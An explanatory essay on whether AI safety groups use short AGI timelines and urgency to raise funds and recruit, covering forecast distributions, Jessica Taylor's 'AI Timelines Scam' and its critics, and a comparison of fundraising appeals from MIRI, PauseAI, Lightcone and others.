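# Short AI timelines and urgency as tools for fundraising and recruitment in AI safety

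## What are AI timelines, and how could a date serve an appeal?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing catastrophe. Many organisations in the field tell donors and potential recruits that dangerous systems may be only a few years away. Critics accuse some of them of moving their predicted dates earlier, or overemphasising the earliest ones, because urgency helps them raise money and recruit people.

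The dates usually refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a study of the field and its donors by Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) claims that the leading AI companies each fit their working definition to their own plans and their own account of the risks. Lowering the bar can bring the date of AGI several years closer without any change in beliefs about the technology.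 In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses that piece in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought. He would set the bar a bit higher but concedes that whether these systems qualify is now debatable.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, while "AGI" is defined by a set of abilities. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could do that while lacking many human abilities, for instance by speeding up science enormously. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood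 it. Very capable AI could also arrive well before its effects do. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord estimated the lag between superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and competence at a senior job at anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. A donor who is given a date for one milestone therefore learns little about when to expect the other, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differences of definition.

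### One belief, several dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. It should give probabilities across a range of years, because nobody has good enough evidence to pick a single year. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 holds the following view.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
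|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 9% | 19% |
| 2030 | 8% | 27% |
| 2031 | 7% | 34% |
| 2032 | 6% | 40% |
| 2033 | 5% | 45% |
| 2034 | 5% | 50% |
| 2035–2044 | 25% | 75% |
| 2045 or later, or never | 25% | |

This forecaster can truthfully say that there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, that the single most likely year (the mode) is 2029, or that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 (the median). Any of these dates could become a headline, and the earliest and latest are six years apart. Someone who wanted to sound calm could use the same table to say that there is a 25% chance of no AGI by the end of 2044. The mode is probably the most misleading of these figures on its own, because it sounds like a prediction even though the forecaster sees an 81% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2029.

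Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. His early-2026 distribution, as Ord presents it, peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. Some stress that the world could change within a few years, because that would matter so much if it happened, while others stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038.

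The meanings of "short" and "long" have also changed. "Short timelines" now means forecasts that give a large probability to AGI or a similar milestone within about five years. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the older usage in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an April 2025 essay in her newsletter *Rising Tide*. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. Their opponents answered that they saw no sign of it coming in the next 30. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016, evidently Karnofsky's, defending the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

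By the time of Toner's essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was giving 2026 or 2027 as possible dates and 2030 as an almost certain limit. Ege Erdil, Ord's pick as a good example of long timelines, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A forecast of 10 to 20 years, once alarming, had therefore become the sceptical position. It is less clear how far this shift extends outside the technology world. A commenter on Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them and answered "not in our lifetimes".

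Two appeals written ten years apart can both use the phrase "short timelines" for very different lengths of time. Anyone who accuses the field of having said "soon" for decades therefore needs to check how many years the word referred to each time.

### Who asks, and for what

The organisations differ widely in what they want from the public. Campos and Schiff trace the field back to small research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and turned to the risks of AI in 2005. Policy work and campaigning grew sharply after ChatGPT made AI a public subject, and some campaigns call for a halt to the development of more powerful systems. Other groups train newcomers or advise people on careers. *Map of AI Safety v2*, a directory of the field, sorts the organisations into 16 categories.

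A research group mostly needs grants and a small number of skilled recruits. Policy groups want influence with officials, and campaigns want attention, volunteers and donations from people who may never have heard of them. Training and career-advice organisations want people to change jobs. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety, also offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Training, mentoring, university posts and lasting institutions are all called field-building, meaning work that increases what the field can do later.

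Most AI safety funding comes from very few sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to build, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety at $409 million, more than twice the total for all the other funders it lists. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. A mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been around for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

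That concentration weakens the crudest version of the charge, that frightened members of the public fund the field. A group that depends on Coefficient's grants has to persuade specialist staff who can examine a forecast themselves. But dates influence specialists too. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that without this view the cause would probably still have been a focus, but not as high a priority as he planned to make it. He defined the milestone and described his confidence as moderate, and the date still helped shape a foundation's priorities. Wealthy donors also remain an audience, since Coefficient is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year.

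### The argument for acting now

Appeals seldom set out their reasoning in full. Spelled out, the urgency argument runs roughly like this:

1. AGI may come soon. **(The date supplies this premise.)**
2. Serious danger comes with it.
3. Help given now does more than help given later.
4. Therefore people should give money, or change careers, now.

A near date for AGI does not show that AGI will be dangerous. Someone can expect AGI in 2029 and also expect it to go well, so an appeal that dwells on the year may offer almost no support for the claim of danger, which is harder to establish.

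The claim that help does more good now than later depends partly on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in three years, a project that takes five to produce results will be too late to influence its arrival. Leverage is the usual term for how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be correct. A commenter replying to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argues that effort has more leverage if timelines are short. The world will have changed less by the time AGI arrives, so people can aim their work better. Early arrival is also riskier, which in the commenter's view makes most interventions count for more. Ord accepts one reason for haste that doesn't depend on a particular date, which is that fewer people work on the problem now than probably will later. He also lists kinds of work, such as founding a research field, that take years to produce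 results and so do more good if AGI arrives later.

An appeal can be urgent without a near date. Toner describes an older argument that AI might be 10 or 20 years off and preparation could take decades, so work should begin at once. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers no date at all. Its page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* says that the wait could be ten years or that a breakthrough could come tomorrow, and it calls for a prompt response because nobody knows. Such an appeal doesn't need a forecast, whereas one based on 2029 would lose much of its force without it.

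Even if every premise is true, it follows only that people should help now, not that they should help the organisation making the appeal. Supporting that further claim requires evidence about the organisation, which forecasts do not contain.

An appeal may contain both a threat date, the year in which the danger will supposedly arrive, and a response deadline, the day by which the donor or applicant must act. The response deadline usually comes from an administrative calendar. According to Manifund, for example, BlueDot set 11 November 2026 as the last day to apply for a five-day course for founders that starts on 16 November. Coefficient's call for people to start new AI safety organisations has no deadline. A reader can check a response deadline within weeks, but it may take years to find out that a threat date was wrong. An appeal is flawed if it treats the urgency of one date as support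 for the other, since even a firm forecast of AGI in 2029 gives no reason to donate by Friday rather than the following Monday.

### Three ways to bend a date

A broad forecast covers many possible dates, so a group can pick the one that suits it. Ord warned in his interview with Wiblin that uncertainty does not entitle anyone to choose whichever timeline is most convenient. A group might do so in three ways, which critics often conflate although each requires different evidence.

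The simplest case is misstatement, where a group announces a date that its own people do not believe. Showing this requires a record of what those people think when they are not raising money or recruiting, such as internal memos, private messages or wagers. Conduct is weaker evidence than it looks. Paying into a pension while talking about 2029 does not show that a campaigner is insincere, because the forecaster in the table above would have good reason to do both.

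Selective emphasis involves no false statement. A group believes its whole forecast but puts "10% by 2028" at the top of its fundraising letter and the median of 2034 in a technical appendix. Anyone can compare the group's full public forecast with its appeals to see where each figure appears and whether the choice changes with the audience. A fair defence is that an early arrival of AGI may deserve more attention than its probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared for it, just as people who warn about floods talk about the bad years. The defence fails if readers come away thinking that the early date is the likely one.

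Motivated reasoning is the hardest to detect because the belief is sincere. A person whose salary, friendships and sense of purpose depend on the problem being urgent may examine arguments for a late date more harshly than arguments for an early one, without noticing. Their private memos would then match their public statements, so the evidence has to come from comparing whether people who gain from urgency forecast earlier dates than equally informed people who do not.

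Even a clear gap between the two groups would be ambiguous. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that surveys of AI experts might lean towards short timelines because enthusiasts are the ones who engage with the question. AI safety organisations could likewise be full of people who joined because they already expected AGI early. To distinguish this selection effect from motivated reasoning, a critic would need forecasts from the same people before and after they took the job.

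## Who says short timelines are used to raise money, and what do they claim?

Jessica Taylor argued at length that short timelines are used to raise money in her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She had taken part in conversations about AI risk, and she wrote about forecasters' incentives, mostly leaving the technical case against near AGI to others. She proposed a mechanism by which this could happen, and her readers found most of the weak points that later versions of the argument share.

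### Taylor's argument

Taylor first argues that optimists tend to win grants. The leader of an expensive project has to persuade funders that it is worth the price, and an AI project is worth more if powerful AI is achievable soon. Her example is the Human Brain Project, an attempt to simulate a human brain on computers. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would succeed by 2019. The European Union gave it €1.3 billion, and Taylor says it was widely regarded as a failure as early as 2013.

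Fear of a rival can also increase funding. Taylor cites the "missile gap", the false belief that the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than the United States, which she calls a US Air Force lie. A commenter objected that the source she linked describes bad intelligence and political manipulation rather than a lie. In computing, she compares this to the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which the Japanese government launched in 1982. It aimed to create artificial intelligence through massively parallel logic programming, in which many processors work through logical rules at the same time. The project received about $400 million (roughly $730 million in 2019 money), and most observers think it failed.

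Taylor heard similar reasoning in discussions of AI risk. People told her that someone careless would soon develop AGI, so careful people had to develop it first and plan in private. She thought this kind of story gives whoever tells it a moral claim to resources, and that exaggerating it leaves a community less able to notice real threats.

The two failures show that governments will pay for promises of near AI, but not that Markram or the Japanese planners disbelieved what they promised, since people also fail to deliver on promises they sincerely believe. Taylor also chose two projects that were funded. To find out whether near dates attract funding, she would need to look at proposals that promised fast results and were rejected, and at proposals that made modest promises and were funded.

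A safety charity's incentives also differ from those in these cases. Markram was selling a machine, and a funder who wants one would always rather have it sooner. A safety group raises money for prevention, and a very near date makes its slower projects look pointless. A cynical fundraiser for such a group would want a date near enough to alarm people but far enough away for their money to matter. That pressure is weaker than the one Taylor describes, and for some groups it might even favour later dates.

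She also complains about secrecy. She describes an AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret, and that revealing them would help others build AGI even sooner. A colleague she told about this called it a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. One commenter guessed that she meant the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

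Some of her readers thought the secrecy was sensible. If a forecaster expects AGI soon because two techniques would work well together, publishing the reason might prompt somebody to combine them. But another reader pointed out that the forecaster could still publish the probabilities and say roughly how much of the reasoning rests on private technical views and how much on base rates. That seems a fair minimum for any organisation that wants donations based on a forecast it won't explain.

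Taylor then describes how AI researchers treat doubters. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the techniques of the time could not produce general intelligence, and other researchers shunned him. Her modern example is Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. In 2018 Marcus tweeted an article in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, seemed to agree with him that deep learning needed to be extended before it could reason. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, replied that saying something louder is not the same as saying it first. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, told Marcus to stop making a career of criticism without offering practical alternatives, and Steven Hansen of DeepMind thought Marcus should address the field rather than the press. Taylor infers that if critics must propose their own route to AGI before anyone will listen, every acceptable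 criticism leaves some route to AGI open, and the belief that AGI is near survives.

This is the weakest part of the essay. Lipton commented that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context, that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus, and that Marcus tended to talk it up. Taylor apologised and added a note. LeCun was also telling audiences at the time that truly intelligent machines were very far off. People who scold a critic but expect AGI later than he does are unlikely to be defending short timelines. Taylor answered that the norms they enforce protect the belief in short timelines whatever they personally think. That is possible, but she needed separate evidence for it.

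Her conclusion is harsher than her evidence supports. She describes the public as dupes of a lie, and cites a 2019 finding that 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. But she concedes that the pressures operate whether or not anyone is conscious of them. She says she is not arguing that because business is wrong about timelines, the opposite must be right. She also agrees that technical arguments matter, and says she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought those for near AGI had merit.

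### Is an honest mistake a scam?

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, objected to using "lie" and "scam" for what he called honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. He argued that if he called Taylor a liar and then explained that he only meant she had some biases, like everyone else, she would rightly take offence. He later expanded the complaint into a post called "Against Lie Inflation".

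Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying, and that he ran a pyramid scheme regardless. Her reply is good, but the comparison is limited. An auditor can show that a pyramid scheme is a fraud without asking what its operator believed, because the money is not in the accounts. Nobody can check a 2029 forecast that way before 2029. The nearest substitute is to examine the technical reasoning and show that it is bad, which Taylor chose not to do.

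One commenter looked at some preliminary technical notes and found that much of the disagreement depended on a single guess. The notes gave a 99% chance that the number of lifetimes of experience needed to train a human-level AI would be more than 10,000 times the number of Go games needed to train AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The commenter put the chance at about 50% and could see no clear basis for the higher figure. Anyone who accepts the 99% figure will find short timelines so implausible that they look for a social explanation of why others believe them, but there is much less need for one at 50%.

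The essay has also aged badly. Five years later, a reader remarked that the people Taylor thought deluded now looked very accurate. Another commenter, who had worried in 2019 about a coming crash in AI's reputation, wrote six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. They added that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated it. The executives' ten-year forecast runs until 2029, so it remains open. Still, on Taylor's account the incentives in 2019 all favoured hype, and the hype was closer to the truth than she was, so a bias towards a belief is a reason to check it but doesn't show that it's false.

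### Pressures in the other direction

Alexander's other main objection was that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards Democrats or Republicans. If the same kind of evidence is available for any conclusion, it should not change anyone's mind.

Other commenters suggested what that opposite essay might say. One argued that most AI researchers believed in long timelines and associated short ones with hype. This commenter said that researchers who had lived through an "AI winter", a period when funding dried up after inflated promises, feared another one, so caution about dates protected their grants and reputations. The commenter listed prominent scientists who had called AGI distant, including LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Another commenter said that researchers could get most of the benefits of hype without the awkwardness by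 saying that AGI is very far away but narrow applications of AI will be profound, since this lets them be important without ever having to think about catastrophe.

Taylor accepted that there was pressure towards mainstream opinion, which then included medium and long timelines, but she didn't accept that the two essays would have been equally good. She said that courts hear one side's case without requiring it to argue the other's, and that she could not prove that no equally strong case existed. That is true, but a court also hears the other side before it reaches a verdict, and her title states a conclusion.

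Alexander also said that most of the people he knew who were pushing short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticised were AI professors. He took this to show that business over-optimism was irrelevant. Another commenter countered that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because they sell advice. The commenter argued that think tanks can promote themselves by describing a technology as having great opportunities and great risks that people will need guidance to navigate.

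That short comment is closer to the charge against AI safety organisations than most of Taylor's essay is. It explains why a nonprofit might exaggerate danger, but not why it would claim the danger is near, since a think tank can also sell advice about a technology that is 30 years away. It also leaves open how strong the pressure is. Another commenter agreed with Taylor that the incentive to predict AGI soon operates quite strongly in practice but also, without contradiction, gave short timelines a significant probability.

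One commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it was hard to tell which scam Taylor was talking about. The commenter thought it reasonable to say that technology executives were inflating their expectations, but didn't think it followed that safety researchers who kept some of their strategy private were part of the same problem. The commenter also raised a possible innocent explanation, that planners may rationally give extra weight to early scenarios, which can look from outside like a distorted forecast. Someone replied that planners should settle the probabilities before weighting them.

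To make progress, Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor's case would be much stronger if many of them privately expected AGI to arrive late and felt unable to admit it, but if they were hiding early dates, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

### Doubts about the dates, without a fundraising motive

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that nobody has a sound argument for any particular date for superintelligence. ("Doomers" is the opponents' name for people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity. He apologises for using it and says that no other name is as widely understood.) People in the movement generally expect superintelligence within five or ten years, he writes, and mostly defend this by citing the intuitions of technologists who already agree with them.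 In his view, presenting the forecast as a spread of probabilities doesn't help, because the probabilities must also come from reasons, good or bad.

Landau-Taylor exempts the movement's leading thinkers from part of this. He says they tend to believe that an AI takeover could well happen soon and that this possibility alone justifies extreme action, while the confident, numerical forecasts come from their followers. Yudkowsky has spoken against timelines. Landau-Taylor sees the same split among early Christians and among Marxists waiting for the end of capitalism. The apostles said no one could know the day of Christ's return, while ordinary believers expected to live to see it.

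He doesn't say anywhere in the essay that anyone shortens a timeline to raise money. He does discuss funding, including about $15 million that he says Open Philanthropy directed in 2024 to small AI policy organisations, which give activists a stable career. But he uses these sums to show that the movement is gaining power. He complains that people assume urgency without justifying it, and that it makes them rush to act even if their strategy is unsound. Both criticisms could be true even if the forecasts are entirely sincere.

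He also applies his scepticism unevenly. He insists that there is no firm ground for predicting any technological breakthrough, but then says that greatly enhanced human intelligence would more likely take a century or several centuries than 25 years. He supports this timeline with only the kind of intuition he objects to in others. The lack of a good forecast also does not mean that AGI is distant. One reader of the essay pointed out that defences against asteroids are worth building even though nobody knows that one will strike next year.

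Another commenter on the essay offered an explanation that requires no bad motive. This commenter argued that many people with short timelines can repeat sound-looking arguments from others but did not reach their dates by working through those arguments. If so, a date can spread through a community by deference, and a few confident people at the top can set it for everyone. Fundraisers would then be passing on a belief they had never checked, which is a fault, but not the one Taylor's title suggests.

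Landau-Taylor returned to the subject in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which compares fear of AI with earlier predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, from bombing in the 1930s to nuclear winter in the 1980s. He thinks these stories follow a common course. Thinkers show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, then some of them use looser assumptions to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Some come to believe in the early date partly because of ideology and psychological pressure. Activists, journalists and novelists then repeat the story without the caveats.

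This account contains two of the faults that critics tend to conflate. Thinkers who talk themselves into an early date are guilty of motivated reasoning, while popularisers who repeat the vivid year without its conditions are guilty of selective emphasis. *AI 2027* is his example of thinkers giving caveats themselves. Its title used the year its authors thought most likely, while a footnote gave their later medians, which ranged from 2028 to 2032. They moved the clarification to the front after readers misunderstood them. Palladium treats this as careful behaviour, but a less generous critic would ask why the medians were originally in a footnote.

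Money barely comes up here either. Donations to professional activists appear once, in a list of things that frightened people might do, alongside not having children and no longer saving for retirement. The historical comparison is also limited, because no historian would have survived a correct prediction of apocalypse, so every prediction on record failed. Landau-Taylor partly admits the comparison's limits when he says that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits.

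### Which organisations do the critics mean?

Taylor's own examples are mostly AI builders, as are the executives in her survey figure. Her theory of funding fits companies well, because a near date leads investors to expect a return soon. Critics of the companies often also claim that talk of human extinction is a marketing device that makes the product sound powerful.

In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the fear of extinction is demonstrably not a corporate publicity stunt, because people in the field had voiced it for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He thought company leaders were truly frightened of what they might build within a few years and wanted someone to defuse the race.

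The worry is too old for these companies to have invented it, but they could still exploit it, and Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. His reply also concerns the danger more than the date, since people can have feared extinction since the 1990s without expecting it in 2029. His reply defends companies, and a charity can't use it because a charity has no product to advertise and would exaggerate, if at all, to gain donations or influence.

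The two are less separate than this suggests, because people and money have repeatedly moved between them. Landau-Taylor reports that Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. From 2015 to 2022, leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, openly supported recruitment by AI companies at the movement's conferences. If this history is right, people who warned that powerful AI was achievable thereby raised a great deal of money for companies whose work they feared. Most of the nonprofits surely didn't intend this.

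Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* similarly allows that the doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith while others with different intentions exploit them.

Sorted by target and by fault, the accusations look like this:

| Critic | Target | Alleged fault | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Mainly AI projects and companies, plus a secretive AI organisation | Motivated reasoning, in the language of misstatement | Forecasts by the same people before and after their income depended on them |
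| Commenter on think tanks | Nonprofits and universities | An incentive to exaggerate danger, with no particular fault alleged | Warnings from nonprofits compared with those of equally informed people who sell no advice |
| Landau-Taylor | The AI safety movement, especially its followers | Unfounded belief | A track record for the forecasting methods |
| Palladium | Thinkers, then activists and the media | Motivated reasoning, then selective emphasis | Original forecasts set beside popular versions |
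| Critics whom Krueger answers | AI companies | Fear used as publicity | Internal company discussions of why to mention extinction |
| Big Technology | People who exploit the doomers' warnings | Opportunism | Private views of those who repeat the warnings |

The table includes no accusation that a named nonprofit told the public one date while its staff believed a later one, which is the accusation that would matter most to a donor. Neither Taylor nor Landau-Taylor documents such a case. The closest Taylor comes is a colleague's remark about an organisation she does not name. Neither of them compares a fundraising letter with its writers' full forecast to test for selective emphasis.

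## How do AI safety groups use urgency when they ask for donations?

The public appeals of AI safety groups contain fewer predicted dates for AGI than Taylor's charge would suggest. They put a lot of time pressure on donors, but most of it comes from matching grants, Christmas and how much money the groups have left.

### An appeal for more urgency

Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, an online show about whether AI will wipe out humanity. His donation appeal after the show's first year relies openly on urgency. He writes that surveys show the public already agrees with him about how severe the risk is, but "what's missing is urgency". He wants to move the average person from abstract, long-term worry to alarm, because alarmed people would demand much stronger AI policy. He says donations pay for production and marketing, which make the audience grow faster and help the show achieve its mission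 sooner, "hopefully before it's too late".

Shapira is open about creating urgency, which is the purpose of his show. But his case for donations depends on a date, and he doesn't give one. He asks readers whether they want their families to go on living through "these next 10-20 years and beyond", and he worries that AI may "soon" cause extinction. Both phrases are consistent with expecting AGI in two years or in fifteen.

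The difference matters because he says the show's audience has been doubling every three months with minimal marketing, and that advertising brings forward viewers whom the show would eventually reach anyway. The part of a donation spent on advertising therefore mainly helps the show reach people sooner. Reaching a given audience six months early could be worth a lot if the danger is two years away, but is worth very little if it is fifteen years away. A show with 10,000 viewers (an invented figure) that kept doubling at that rate would have more than 600 million after four years, so in the fifteen-year case its growth would have to level off long before the danger arrived, with or without advertising.

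Shapira also gives reasons to donate that don't depend on AI timelines. The show costs about $200,000 a year, and he takes no income from it. One viewer's gift of more than $25,000 helped him hire a full-time producer, and he says more prominent guests followed.

### An appeal based on a budget

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is at least as alarmed as Shapira. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) told its supporters that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. In the same post, it wrote, "We aren't in urgent need of more funds." It had planned its first formal fundraiser since 2019, but it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. It expected to end the year with about $16 million, enough for just over two years.

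This would be an odd post to publish if MIRI were trying to use fear to raise money. MIRI did still invite donations, partly to learn whether funders of its technical research would also support its new work on policy and public communication. A cynic could argue that being candid one year makes an appeal more believable the next. Even so, the post shows that a group can be extremely alarmed about AI without being worried about its own finances.

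A year later MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million by midnight on 31 December. It expected to finish 2025 with $10 million, which would last about 15 months at its median 2026 budget of $8 million. It aims to hold two years' worth of funding, or $16 million, so it was $6 million short. This calculation doesn't depend on any opinion about AGI. The deadline mattered because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had offered to match the first $1.6 million in donations, but only those made by then.

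Most of MIRI's appeal describes past and planned work, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI conceded that it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently. It said that the next few years "may be an especially important window of opportunity", which could refer to politics as easily as to technology.

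In the comments on MIRI's appeal, a reader asked why donors should choose the institute over other groups. An employee, who stressed that this was a personal opinion, pointed to its earlier theoretical research and to the book.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from individual donors, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 71% of that arrived on or after 25 December, and almost a third on the last day. The fundraiser's deadline may explain this timing, but so may the end of the American tax year. Only an experiment could show whether a deadline increases giving or merely concentrates it in the final days.

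MIRI received its biggest gifts after the fundraiser's deadline. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as all the December donors. Public appeals may therefore be poor evidence of what persuades the people who provide most of the money. MIRI's updates page listed no new fundraiser in autumn 2026, which is unsurprising because the group had roughly tripled its reserves.

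### Nine appeals compared

PauseAI, a protest movement that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, also uses urgency to ask for donations, as do its separate American and British organisations. In December 2025, PauseAI tried to raise €21,000, enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month for a year. PauseAI UK told donors it had only about three months of funding left. PauseAI US titled one appeal "Help Us Pause AI Before It's Too Late". In another, it asked for $10,000 to buy software that would help supporters call their representatives, and cited more than a thousand calls already made.

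In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, the campaign group ControlAI estimates that about $50 million a year would give it "a concrete chance" of securing an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the next few years. It says that funding of $500 million or more would improve the odds further.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, wrote in late 2025 that it had less than a month of cash and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million.

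The table is a convenience sample of appeals by well-known groups, taken from public web pages that date from 2024 to 2026 or, if undated, seem to come from that period. It excludes emails to supporters and private pitches to wealthy donors. It also excludes the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Futures Project, but their absence is not evidence of how they raise money. A dash in the table means neither yes nor no.

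| Group | Date of appeal | Threat date | Response deadline | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | December 2024 | None | None, though gifts in "the next few months" would be especially useful | Testing support for a new strategy |
| MIRI | December 2025 | None; the next few years may be important | 31 December 2025 | $6 million gap, matching money, book and policy work |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Late 2025 | None; AI will be a big deal "probably reasonably soon" | Under a month of cash | Risk of closure, matching money, reach of its websites |
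| PauseAI | Undated | None | None | Protests, events and media coverage |
| PauseAI | December 2025 | None | Christmas, for matching money | Ten volunteer stipends |
| PauseAI US | Undated | None; "before it's too late" | None | Local groups and meetings with lawmakers |
| PauseAI UK | Undated | – | About three months of cash | Salaries and core costs |
| ControlAI | Undated | –; "the next few years" refers to a ban | – | A budget for a stated goal |
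| Shapira, for Doom Debates | Undated | None; "soon", with 10–20 years mentioned | None | Audience growth, guests and a producer's pay |

Seven of the nine appeals give no year in which the writer expects AGI or a catastrophe. Wording like "before it's too late" is more common, and it helps fundraisers because no passing date can prove it wrong. In *Support our mission*, for example, the research group FAR.AI writes that the window for integrating AI safely into society is narrowing. Donors can't hold anyone to a statement like that, so the groups don't deserve full credit for leaving out dates.

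Some appeals give other reasons to donate. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asks for $3.9 million because the group has strong job applicants and might otherwise hire too few of them. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, advertises donation matching until 31 March 2026, describes its alumni's careers and quotes praise from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who advises donors.

Greg Colbourn, an individual donor, gave one of the more definite time horizons. In *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, he announced that he had given $180,000 to PauseAI and its American counterpart, and called on others to give significant amounts. He wrote that such efforts were pretty much the only way people would survive "the next 5-10 years".

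A group can also use a forecast of short timelines to show donors its influence, as Lightcone does in its appeal. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027* and claims roughly 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, though it reports that the forecasters put Lightcone's share closer to 15%. It says that people have viewed the scenario more than nine million times, and calculates that the same traffic would have cost about $20 million in advertising. It also tells donors that it agrees with critics who think the scenario's timelines are too short.

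Lightcone's admission that it thinks the date in *AI 2027* is wrong is unusually honest for a fundraising text. Someone who donates because the scenario reached so many people is rewarding the spread of that date. Lightcone argues that, whatever the year, the future will probably look more like this scenario than like any other story written about it. It guesses that the attention did good overall but says this is not obvious.

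### A case for a pause that doesn't need a precise date

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued in April 2025 that people in AI safety spend far too much effort on timelines. In her view, they have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, so they should be working on solutions. She says a pause makes sense under many forecasts because the demand doesn't depend on exactly how far AI has advanced since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. She thinks something is wrong with a plan that has to change whenever a new model shifts the forecasts.

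Elmore also complains that dates lead to bad planning. She says people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one, which is often worse, as though work that continued past their median date for AGI counted for nothing. But a long project can do good before it is finished, and AGI may well arrive after the median date. She is right, and donors whose median is 2030 likewise have no reason to reject every project that pays off in 2031.

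Her argument still depends on a rough date, because "too close" is a forecast, if a vague one. Moving the expected arrival from 2028 to 2035 would barely affect the case for a pause, but moving it to 2085 would weaken the case badly, because a pause today would then give up decades of benefits for little extra safety. She is best understood as indifferent to small revisions, which seems a reasonable basis for an appeal.

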